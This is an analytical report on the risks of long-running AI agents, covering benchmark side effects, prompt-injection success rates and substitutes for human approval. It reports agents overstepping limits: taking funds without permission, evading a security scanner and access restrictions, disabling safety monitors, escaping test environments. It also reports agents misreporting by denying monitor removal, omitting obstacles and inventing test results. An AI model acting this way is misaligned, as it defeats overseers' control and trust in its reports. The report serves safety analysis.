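The risk of harm compounds over a long task, just as the risk of failure does. If each action has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, an agent that takes 300 actions has a 26% chance of doing harm at least once, and one that takes 3,000 has a 95% chance. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it batched its actions, which would put the risk for a typical task at 38%.

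This calculation assumes that each action's chance of causing harm is independent of the others. Harmful actions probably come in clusters, since an agent that has misunderstood which folder it may clear out will delete many files in a row. If they came in bursts of ten, the same average of 0.1% would mean one burst in every 10,000 actions. The chance of harm would then fall to 3% over 300 actions and 26% over 3,000, but each run that went wrong would do more damage.

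Actions also differ in how much damage they can do. In *OSWorld 2.0*, about 14% of agents' actions were waiting, which is almost harmless, and about 25% were terminal commands, any of which might change hundreds of files. A long run of reading and scrolling is therefore safer than a short one that sends emails and deletes folders.

### Side effects that the scores miss

OSWorld 2.0 scores agents on whether they finish the job. For some tasks, Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the agent had caused damage. Four of their eight safety checks cover leaked passwords or keys, an overfilled disk, damaged documents and programs left running. The other four cover changes that weaken the computer's security, such as giving a user account extra privileges. Yuan and colleagues report examples from these checks but no overall failure rate.

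In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete a machine-learning project and upload the code to the code-hosting site GitLab. At step 36 it opened a file of credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. At step 56 it read a program that contained a secret key. By step 391 it had uploaded the program with the key still inside, and it took the uploaded file as a sign that it had succeeded. The run earned full marks. The key was a planted fake, but the owner of a real one would have had to cancel and replace it.

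In another task, an agent noted that the disk had about 398 MB of free space and then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which left no space. A third agent, GPT-5.5, was putting a spinning logo into a presentation when the software became unstable. The agent forced the program to close five times. When a prompt appeared to recover the open document, the agent chose to discard the recovery data and confirmed the choice at a second prompt.

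These are harms, or would be on a real user's computer. Yuan and colleagues also checked all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for a broader range of unsafe behaviour. Agents extracted hidden application data in 30 runs (about 14%) and bypassed the visible interface in 72 (about 33%). Many of these runs involved only shortcuts. In the table below, the counts come from the audit, and the last column is an interpretation of what each behaviour could do to a user. One run can appear in several rows.

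| Behaviour | GPT-5.5, of 108 runs | Claude Opus 4.7, of 108 runs | Harm or shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden browser data | 14 | 14 | shortcut, unless the data is private |
| Reading an application's internal database | 2 | 0 | shortcut, unless the data is private |
| Changing the system environment | 6 | 35 | depends on the change and whether it outlasts the run |
| Forcing applications to close | 11 | 12 | harm if the user had unsaved work |
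| Changing an application's internal data | 6 | 1 | shortcut that skips the application's own checks |
| Using hidden functions of a website | 6 | 3 | shortcut that skips the site's own checks |
| Reusing a login session to act | 7 | 5 | use of the user's identity in a way the user may not have allowed |

In the hotel booking task with the drifting advertisement, GPT-5.5 could not get past the advertisement, so it reached the checkout page without using the visible booking controls. The shortcut was harmless here. GPT-5.5 selected the right hotel and suite, stopped before entering personal details as the user had asked, and earned full marks. But a habit of taking such shortcuts is risky, because websites put their warnings and confirmation buttons in the visible interface, and an agent that bypasses the interface misses them.

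The forced closures, which occurred in 23 runs (about 11%), are more worrying because an office computer may have someone's half-written report open in the same program. A benchmark machine holds only the files for the task.

### Damage that lasts until someone looks

Ordinary accidents with coding agents give a better idea of how much such behaviour harms people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents misused their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet led to known damage.

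Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise altering files, 39% deletion, and 17% leaks of secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Many of the causes were ordinary. One agent deleted files the user had asked it to archive. Another tried to delete a file with an unusual name, but the computer interpreted the name as the user's entire home folder.

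Agents usually did not acknowledge the harm they had caused. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. A user who reads only the agent's closing summary would therefore miss most of these accidents.

In the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. The share is probably lower for accidents in general, because people don't report damage they never discover. It would be lower still for overnight work, where users can't notice the harm until the next morning at the earliest. By then, the agent may have done hours of further work based on a damaged file.

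Finding a problem quickly does not always help. Of the reports that recorded whether users could recover, 40% described a permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial), 29% a recovery that took considerable effort, and 31% an easy recovery. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so people working with ordinary documents could fare worse.

An unauthorised action can also go unnoticed for months. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), an internal OpenAI model was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency on 26 June. It needed test funds, which have no real value, and took them from an account it had no permission to use. Its written reasoning addressed permission and concluded that the action was acceptable. Its final report described the task as complete but omitted the source of the funds. OpenAI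 discovered the incident on 25 September, 13 weeks later.

The loss in this case was trivial, but a real payment could have gone unreported in the same way. Products often lack the means to intervene in time. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an independent assessment of 100 commercial and public agents, which found that 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Another 37% keep good logs but have weak defences, so their owners can trace the damage afterwards but not prevent it. The assessment rates how products are designed, not how often they cause harm.

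### Instructions that lose their hold

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness usually replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary may leave out a rule from the user's first message, such as "don't change anything in the archive folder".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 28 of its 290 reports partly to instructions lost in this way, and 38 to instructions that the agent still had but ignored. A more obedient model might reduce the second problem but not the first, because it can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

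Repeated compaction makes the loss more likely. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. The user would see no sign of the loss, because the agent would keep working as before until it reached the archive folder.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's models, including one designed for very long runs. They remembered instructions less well as runs got longer. When OpenAI trained the long-run model specifically to remember its instructions, it kept to them for longer.

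Harnesses are improving too. In September, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that remain available after its context window fills up, and search earlier parts of the session for details the notes omit. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding things in long texts. It scored 96.3%, compared with Sol's 73.8%, on a test that hides eight similar items in text of 512,000 to a million tokens, the chunks in which models process text. These changes should reduce forgetting, but an agent will search for a rule only if it suspects the rule exists.

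An agent can also remember an instruction but misjudge its scope. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent was repairing a testing system after someone had told it not to send messages on the company's chat application. The agent took this instruction as permission to switch off the alerts that warned the security team about misbehaving agents, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A person watching could have corrected the mistake in a sentence.

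### Agents that keep trying

OpenAI built a model for very long runs and gave it to a limited number of employees after it disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported that when the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a method that significantly improved on earlier results. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, and after about an hour it got past a restriction on outside access and published the result.

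Less persistent models had given up on the public submission at this point. OpenAI says they had not found a way around the restriction, so respect for the rule may have had little to do with why they stopped. A restriction that holds for 20 minutes may pass a short test but fail during an overnight run.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure did little harm, and arguably some good, but nobody could have reversed it. If an agent published a client's accounts this way, its owner couldn't withdraw them either.

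In another task, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model found a way around the scanner and told the user that it was doing this to evade it. OpenAI concluded that each action in such a sequence could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. Its controls had judged each action separately, blocking prohibited ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. Even an alert person who saw only the latest action could have approved it, as with Hossain and colleagues' report full of invoice rows.

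OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and built tests from the incidents. It also gave users a better view of what the agent had done and added monitoring of the whole trajectory. It then replayed a small set of earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

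Some of those judgements depended on luck. In one case, the computer had stopped responding to commands, and the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model went looking through other machines without a good reason. Some of them belonged to its user's colleagues, and it failed to get into those.

OpenAI also said in July that it had observed no serious circumvention since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. OpenAI can only count the incidents it notices, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. The model that took the test funds did so on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until September. That case may have involved a different model and different safeguards, but it shows how long an incident can go unnoticed.

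### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

In September, OpenAI reported an improvement on a test it had built, in which an agent faces a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and can make progress by attacking something outside its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the forbidden target as a honeypot, meaning that testers planted it as bait.

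A fall from 48% to zero is too large to dismiss as chance in a test of any reasonable size. But the rate in real use may still be above zero. If the test had 100 cases, for example, a true rate of up to about 3% could have produced the same result. The test also covers only one kind of temptation, which OpenAI chose after its agents gave in to a similar one in July.

In a second test, closer to desktop work, OpenAI ran several models without the usual extra protections on computer-use tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour. The share of bad outcomes was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these figures overstate the risk in ordinary work. OpenAI also designed the test and sells Astra, which had the lowest rate, so an independent replication would be very useful.

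On 6 October, about a month after the launch, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitoring while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company did not know whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and The Korea Times quotes it as saying it had no "satisfying explanation".

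One incident doesn't refute the test, which measured something else. But it means users can't treat the 0% as a guarantee that Astra will stay within its limits during a long coding job, or that it will report exceeding them.

OpenAI's later models did not improve steadily. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. OpenAI says this model stays within scope more often than GPT-5.6 Terra, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives no rate for either.

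OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is a serious step backwards for someone who returns to a finished run after eight hours, because the report is often the only part of the run they read.

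The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than in real work, which would make all such results less informative. There is no direct evidence that this explains Astra's 0%.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text through the same channel and may act on both. In the expense claim, for example, a fake receipt in the inbox might contain a line telling the agent to replace the researcher's bank details. An agent that reads emails and websites for hours is exposed to more text that an attacker could have written.

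Developers measure the danger by attacking their own agents and counting how often the attacks succeed. The security company Gray Swan maintains one such test, which has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, including coding, software tools and screen control. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts. The figures are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 figures come only from The Space Lab, a less established source.

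| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

According to The Space Lab, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Repeated attempts made success about ten times as likely. An attacker who knows the address of an inbox that an agent reads can easily send 15 emails.

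In Anthropic's own test of agents in a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, the reverse of their order in Gray Swan's test. A buyer can't assume that the model with the best score in one setting is the safest in another. With auto mode, which also scans incoming text for hidden instructions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

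Real attackers also aren't limited to the attacks in a test. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that no attack succeeded in an outside test of Claude Code's auto mode commissioned by Anthropic, but that an independent researcher then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The results are compatible because the commissioned test measured resistance to a fixed collection of attacks, while the later attack showed what a specialist could do after studying the product.

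At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser extensions by planting instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that they got Claude's browser extension to send fraudulent emails without the user's knowledge and OpenAI's Atlas browser to make private code public. Google's browser agent resisted the attacks best, and only Google fixed every flaw the researchers reported to it. The demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but they don't measure how often.

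How much a long run adds to the risk depends on how common hostile messages are, which nobody knows. Suppose one in every 1,000 items contains an attack. If 3.7% of attacks succeed, an agent that reads 300 items would have about a 1% chance of falling for one, and an agent that reads 3,000 would have about a 10% chance. If 0.2% succeed, the chance after 3,000 items would be about 0.6%. The model and its safeguards can therefore matter as much as the length of the run.

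Agents may have few safeguards to limit the damage once an attack succeeds. The assessment of 100 agents found that 98% had access to private data, read untrusted material and could send information out, a combination that lets an attacker steal data with one hostile document. Computer-use agents scored an average of zero for controls on their output, according to Help Net Security. Even so, prompt injection plays a part in only 21 of the 290 reports of file damage, and agents harmed users' files far more often through their own mistakes.

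### Runs that last for days

There are few detailed public accounts of agents doing ordinary office work for several days. The Nuro engineer's coding run lasted only one night. Companies have investigated longer runs mainly when something went badly wrong, so the known cases make long runs look worse than they are.

The clearest example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from their closed test environments and, more than 30 hours later, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses, as part of the explanation, difficult tasks that offered no safe way to stop. An agent that can't succeed and has no accepted way to give up may try to get around the limits of its task.

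The delay before the break-in was long enough that anyone who checked the agents' activity once a day, and understood what they saw, would have had a chance to prevent it. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI designed that system after the incident, so the replay shows only that it can detect a case its designers already knew about.

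A new case in September was a fairer test of the monitoring. A model reached the live internet during training, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. Few people who leave an agent running on their own computer have a security team on call. Bloomberg reports that when OpenAI resumed training its most capable models that autumn, it also cut off their internet access.

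### How rare is harm in ordinary use?

Incidents make news because they are unusual. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 158 cases of confirmed harm across 13 products in about two years, while coding agents had millions of users. Many accidents surely went unreported, but even if the true number were a thousand times higher, most users would not have had one.

Agents also respect limits most of the time, even in tests designed to make them fail. OpenAI tested internally how often agents try to get around an automated reviewer's refusal, and measured a rate of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.00% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra made no attempt even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task impossible to finish without evading it. In the data that Anthropic collected, only a small share of agents' actions were irreversible.

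The 0.1% harm rate used above may therefore be much too high. If the true rate were one harmful action in 100,000, a run of 300 actions would have a 0.3% chance of harm and a run of 3,000 would have a 3% chance. Someone who ran one 3,000-action job a week would wait about eight months on average for the first harmful run. A company that ran 1,000 such jobs a week could expect about 30 harmful runs in the first week, and it would have to find them among the roughly 970 that had gone well.

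## Can an agent tell when it should ask?

An agent that asked at the right moments could prevent some of this harm without interrupting the user too often. Current agents are poor at judging when to ask. In an October 2026 test on a simulated phone, the best agent asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and about a third of its questions were unnecessary. When told to ask more, agents request more of the details they need, but they also ask many more unnecessary questions.

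### Missing information and costly actions

An agent should ask a clarifying question when it lacks information it needs. If a user says "book my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant among old reservations, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. The agent should also ask for confirmation when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if it has all the information it needs.

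*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a task that the agent can't complete as the user described it. An agent told to exchange a shirt for a larger size might find two shirts in the order history, then learn that the larger size has sold out. It needs to ask which shirt the user meant and what the user wants instead. If the larger size is available at a higher price, the agent can buy it without more information but should still ask first.

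### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when the average loss a question prevents is greater than *c*, the loss caused by asking. The average loss prevented is *p* × *L* × *r*, where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and *r* is the chance that the person catches the error when asked.

The table assumes that a question costs the user $1, or one minute at $60 an hour. The chances and losses are invented, except for the two lower catch rates for the email, which come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

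| Action | *p* | *L* | *r* | Loss prevented | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a client, attentive user | 2% | $500 | 0.9 | $9.00 | yes |
| Same email, average tester | 2% | $500 | 0.136 | $1.36 | barely |
| Same email, tester after 50 or more prompts | 2% | $500 | 0.05 | $0.50 | no |
| Renaming a file | 2% | $2 | 0.9 | under $0.04 | no |
| Booking a table at a guessed time | 70% | $10 | 0.95 | $6.65 | yes |

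The agent should ask about the email because a mistake would cause a large loss, and it should ask about the restaurant booking because its guess is probably wrong. For the booking, *r* is the chance that the user's answer corrects the action. It is high because the user only has to state a time, whereas a user approving an email has to find the mistake in it.

Under this rule, the agent should send the email without asking if the user is inattentive. Sending it still carries an average loss of $10, of which asking would prevent only 50 cents. The agent could instead save the email as a draft, or the harness could show a clearer request. If that request raised the catch rate to 76%, as the best prompt did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, asking would prevent $7.60 of the loss.

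The rule also leaves out the cost of refusing a correct action. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 8% of harmless requests when shown an ordinary prompt. If each wrongly refused email cost $5 to sort out, that would add an average of about 40 cents to the cost of asking about a harmless email.

This way of thinking goes back to 1999, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, published principles for "mixed-initiative" interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the lead. His prototype, LookOut, read an email and estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting scheduled. It then acted, asked or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own affairs, quotes Horvitz's phrase "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users". It deducts four points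 out of ten when a model's questions miss the most important unknown.

### Developers' rules

An agent can't easily estimate *L*, since it may not know how much a client is worth to the user, so developers also rely on lists of actions that always need a person. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes confirmation prompts before "critical actions" as one of several layers of protection. In 2025, OpenAI's examples of sensitive actions included entering login details and responding to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. OpenAI's rules also cover orders, emails and anything submitted to a third party.

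A list of actions that need approval works even when the agent is sure it is right, as long as something recognises the action. But sending a lunch invitation then requires the same approval as sending a contract, while the agent may be able to rename a file without asking, even if that breaks the links in a spreadsheet. Developers who build their own agents also have to enforce the list themselves, as in OpenAI's example code, where the developer's program has to apply the permission rules.

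OpenAI relies more on the model's judgement when information is missing. It says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the model can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, which lowers *c* because a question no longer stops the whole run. If no reply comes, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters and waits for an answer on consequential ones.

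OpenAI's launch post does not report how often Astra asks when it should. Astra's 2.4% rate of bad outcomes on computer-use tasks is little help in estimating this, because OpenAI switched off its products' usual confirmation policy for that test.

People also differ in how much they want an agent to ask. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, participants wanted agents to explain planned actions and confirm assumptions when a task was ambiguous, consequential or hard to verify. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own." Users who can't check the result by glancing at the screen have more to gain from being asked first.

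### How often agents ask when they should

Only six of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require the agent to ask the user something. On those six, Claude Opus 4.7 had an average partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, although both scored about 49% across the whole benchmark. In weaker runs of the visa-document task, the agent submitted an incomplete application without asking for the missing financial evidence.

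With six tasks, a 53-point difference on one would account for the entire gap between the two models. The partial score also covers everything else in the task, so it doesn't measure asking alone.

*AppWorld-UL* has 516 tasks, all of which require the agent to contact a simulated user. Agents work in replicas of apps such as Amazon and Spotify through code or direct function calls, so the benchmark doesn't test screen control. In one task, the user wants to buy some things for a brother who often forgets to mention items. The brother's payment doesn't match the total, and an agent that points this out learns that he also wanted a shredder.

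Agents earned credit only if they completed the task and asked every required question. Opus 4.7 did both in 48.6% of all tasks. Its success rate was 50.0% on tasks with missing information, 61.8% on tasks that were impossible as stated and 60.8% on tasks that needed confirmation, but only 35.7% on tasks that combined these problems.

GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% overall. When Chen and colleagues gave it all the user's answers in advance, it completed 78.1%, close to the 85.3% it achieved on the original tasks with nothing missing. When the user refused to answer, it completed 12.8%. Most of the lost performance came back once the agent no longer had to ask, though the comparison slightly exaggerates the difficulty of asking. A task counted toward the 41.8% only if the agent also asked the right questions, while the other figures counted any correct result.

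The harness also affects the score. Opus 4.7 got its 48.6% in a set-up where it wrote code, but scored 27.3% when it called the apps' functions directly.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of both missed and unnecessary questions. Its agents operate a simulated iPhone for a fictional user, with a record of 3,051 past events such as restaurant bookings and workouts. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out a detail that, by design, the agent can either work out from the record or get only by asking.

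Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44.2% of the details that only the user knew, while the other six agents asked for between 10.6% and 25.7%. Between 60% and 77% of each agent's requests were for details it needed and had not already asked for. The rest were repeated, irrelevant or for information in the record.

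### Making agents ask more

Ning and colleagues then added a phase before the work began, in which the agent studied the request and the record, listed what was still unclear and asked about it. The table converts their percentages into approximate counts per 100 tasks. A single message to the user can contain several requests.

| Agent | Needed details requested | Needed details missed | Unnecessary requests | Tasks fully correct |
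|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose | 23 | 66 | 15 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the extra phase | 76 | 13 | 102 | 54 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B, asking when it chose | 19 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B, with the extra phase | 61 | 28 | 39 | 35 |

Sonnet 5 sent about 113 more messages per 100 tasks and completed about 15 more tasks correctly, which is nearly eight extra messages for each extra success. At $1 a message, the phase is worthwhile if a failed task costs the user more than about $8. The real cost may be lower because the agent asks its questions at the start, while the user is still at the desk. But it can't ask then about a problem it hasn't discovered yet, such as the inconsistency in the expense claim.

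Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, found no such benefit from forcing an agent to ask. They had a language model rewrite the requests for 74 web tasks as different people might phrase them, including a retired person and a manager with a deadline. Average completion across nine models fell from 69% with the original wording to 44% with the rewritten requests. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. GPT-6 Astra's completion on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1% when it had to ask at least one question before acting.

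The two results differ partly because the agents had different problems. In *iPrefBench*, many tasks depended on facts that only the user had. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 17% of the runs that lost points did so solely because the user had left out a requirement. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the user had stated the requirement and the agent had acted on it but got it wrong, a mistake that asking a question at the start doesn't fix.

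On tasks such as sending an email or making a booking, forcing Astra to ask a question lowered its completion rate from 58.3% to 47.2% when the instructions kept their original wording. The rate fell because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. Runs were still scored against the original instruction, so in some of those marked as failures, Astra may have done what the user had just asked.

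Li and colleagues found a similar flaw in how benchmarks score stopping. In 11% of the runs that lost points, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review the work, and the agent rightly stopped before the final step. The benchmark counted these as failures. In a further 10% or so, the agent stopped early without such a request. Training an agent to maximise this score would discourage both kinds of stop, including the ones users wanted.

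Developers can also directly train an agent to decide when to ask. *ColorAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learns from two versions of the same screenshot. One version trains it when to ask and how to phrase the question. The other includes the user's answer, and the correct response is always to act. Separating the two makes sense because agents can also fail after asking a good question. Chen and colleagues found that some forgot the original requirements once they had an answer, or matched answers to the wrong questions.

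### Mistakes the agent is sure about

The rule depends on an estimate of *p*, and an agent that has made a mistake without noticing will estimate it too low. The agent will then skip the question when the user most needs to be asked.

In the failed runs that Ning and colleagues examined, agents sometimes noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen's written reasoning often mentioned the option of asking, then settled on a guess. In other runs, the agent never noticed that there was a choice. One agent, asked to book a round trip without being told the dates, kept the dates the app had already filled in. An agent can't estimate the chance that a date is wrong if it hasn't considered the date.

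Agents are more likely to ask when they meet a visible obstacle. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable. Giving Qwen the full record of past events improved its inferences about the user's habits, but it asked 21.2% of the needed questions, down from 33.6% without the record.

Unstated restrictions are especially hard for agents to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks that agents carry out with software tools. When the missing information was a restriction, such as a ban on using certain data, agents completed the work in 77.5% of runs but stayed within the restriction in only 4.7%. Nobody had told the agents about these restrictions, so they weren't disobeying, but they seldom asked what they were allowed to do.

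Agents asked more useful questions when the goal was missing from their instructions than when restrictions were missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when restrictions were missing. Both estimates assume that an agent given the answer would do as well as one that had complete instructions from the start.

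An overconfident agent can make expensive mistakes by not asking. Suppose it prepares 1,000 client emails, 20 of which each contain a mistake that would cost $500. It asks about 50 emails it has doubts about, including ten of the bad ones. It puts the chance of a mistake in each of the other 950 at 0.1%, too low to justify a question that costs $1, so it sends them without asking. Ten of those emails contain mistakes, which cost $5,000 in total.

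The true rate among those 950 emails is about 1%. Asking about all of them would cost $950 and save $4,500 if the user caught 90% of the mistakes. If the user caught only 13.6%, it would save $680, less than the questions cost.

Agents adjust somewhat to difficulty. Claude Code, for example, asks for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. A user can also estimate *p* from how often similar runs have failed, without relying on the agent's confidence. Even if the expense agent is confident in the claim at step 492, the user should still assume that the claim is more likely than not to contain an error, because agents get something wrong in most hour-long desktop tasks. If each error cost $50 and the user caught only 13.6% of them, a confirmation request would save at least $3.40 on average, more than three times what it costs.

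## What can replace a person's approval of each action?

Agents often fail to ask when they should, and people often approve without reading, so developers have looked for other ways to stop harmful actions. An isolated environment limits what the agent can reach. Standing rules let the user decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. An automated reviewer, usually a second language model, allows or blocks each action before it runs. A trajectory monitor follows the whole run and pauses it if the actions together do something the user would not have approved.

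The table estimates how each would handle four actions if it worked as its designers intended.

| Action | Isolated environment | User's rules | Reviewer of single actions | Trajectory monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files outside the task's folder | prevents it | prevent it if the rule is "never" | usually blocks it | may react after the first deletion |
| Sending private files to a stranger | prevents it if the network is closed | prevent it if the rule is "never" | usually blocks it | may react too late |
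| Getting round a restriction in many small steps | holds unless it has a flaw | little help | may allow each step | built for this |
| Submitting an expense claim with the wrong allowance | no help if the agent can reach the expense system | only by banning all claims | probably allows it, since the user asked for a claim | only if it compares the form with the policy |

The substitutes work best against actions that are dangerous regardless of the details. When an ordinary action has a wrong detail, as the faulty claim did, none of them can reliably replace a person who knows the facts.

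### Isolated environments

A sandbox is an isolated environment whose limits apply regardless of the model's output. Claude Code's sandbox restricts network access and lets the agent write only to its starting folder and subfolders, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has similar limits by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and didn't need a person's approval.

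Sandboxing suits programming because most of the work happens in one folder. The expense agent needs an inbox, a bank record and the expense system. It can't do its job unless the sandbox allows access to them, but the sandbox then has no way to distinguish a correct claim from a wrong one.

An agent can also do damage inside the sandbox, for example by emptying the project folder. Keeping a copy of the folder solves that problem, but it can't take back anything that has already left the computer. *Shall We Approve?* tested YoloFS, a system that lets an agent work on staged files and undo its changes. On 682 programming tasks where an agent causes harm if it carries out a normal request carelessly, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no protection. The difference could be due to chance, but undoing changes clearly didn't help much on these tasks. One reason is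 that undoing changes can't retrieve a password the agent has already sent.

In response to the latest claims for automated review, Willison looked harder for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A desktop user might, for example, give the agent a folder of receipts instead of the whole inbox. The agent could then prepare an expense claim but would miss an email that arrived while it was working.

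### Rules written in advance

Yan tested whether people could replace repeated approvals with a few rules of their own. A third group, of 35 people, supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping as the two groups described earlier. They first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

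| | Approved every action | Model chose what to show | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules reduced the number of requests but gave the weakest protection. The 20-percentage-point gap between people who wrote rules and people who approved every action remained significant after statistical correction, but the smaller gap with the middle group did not. The time saved compared with approving every action was also too small to be reliable.

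The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 excess actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, or 67%. People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of excess action. Setting rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show why they approved more.

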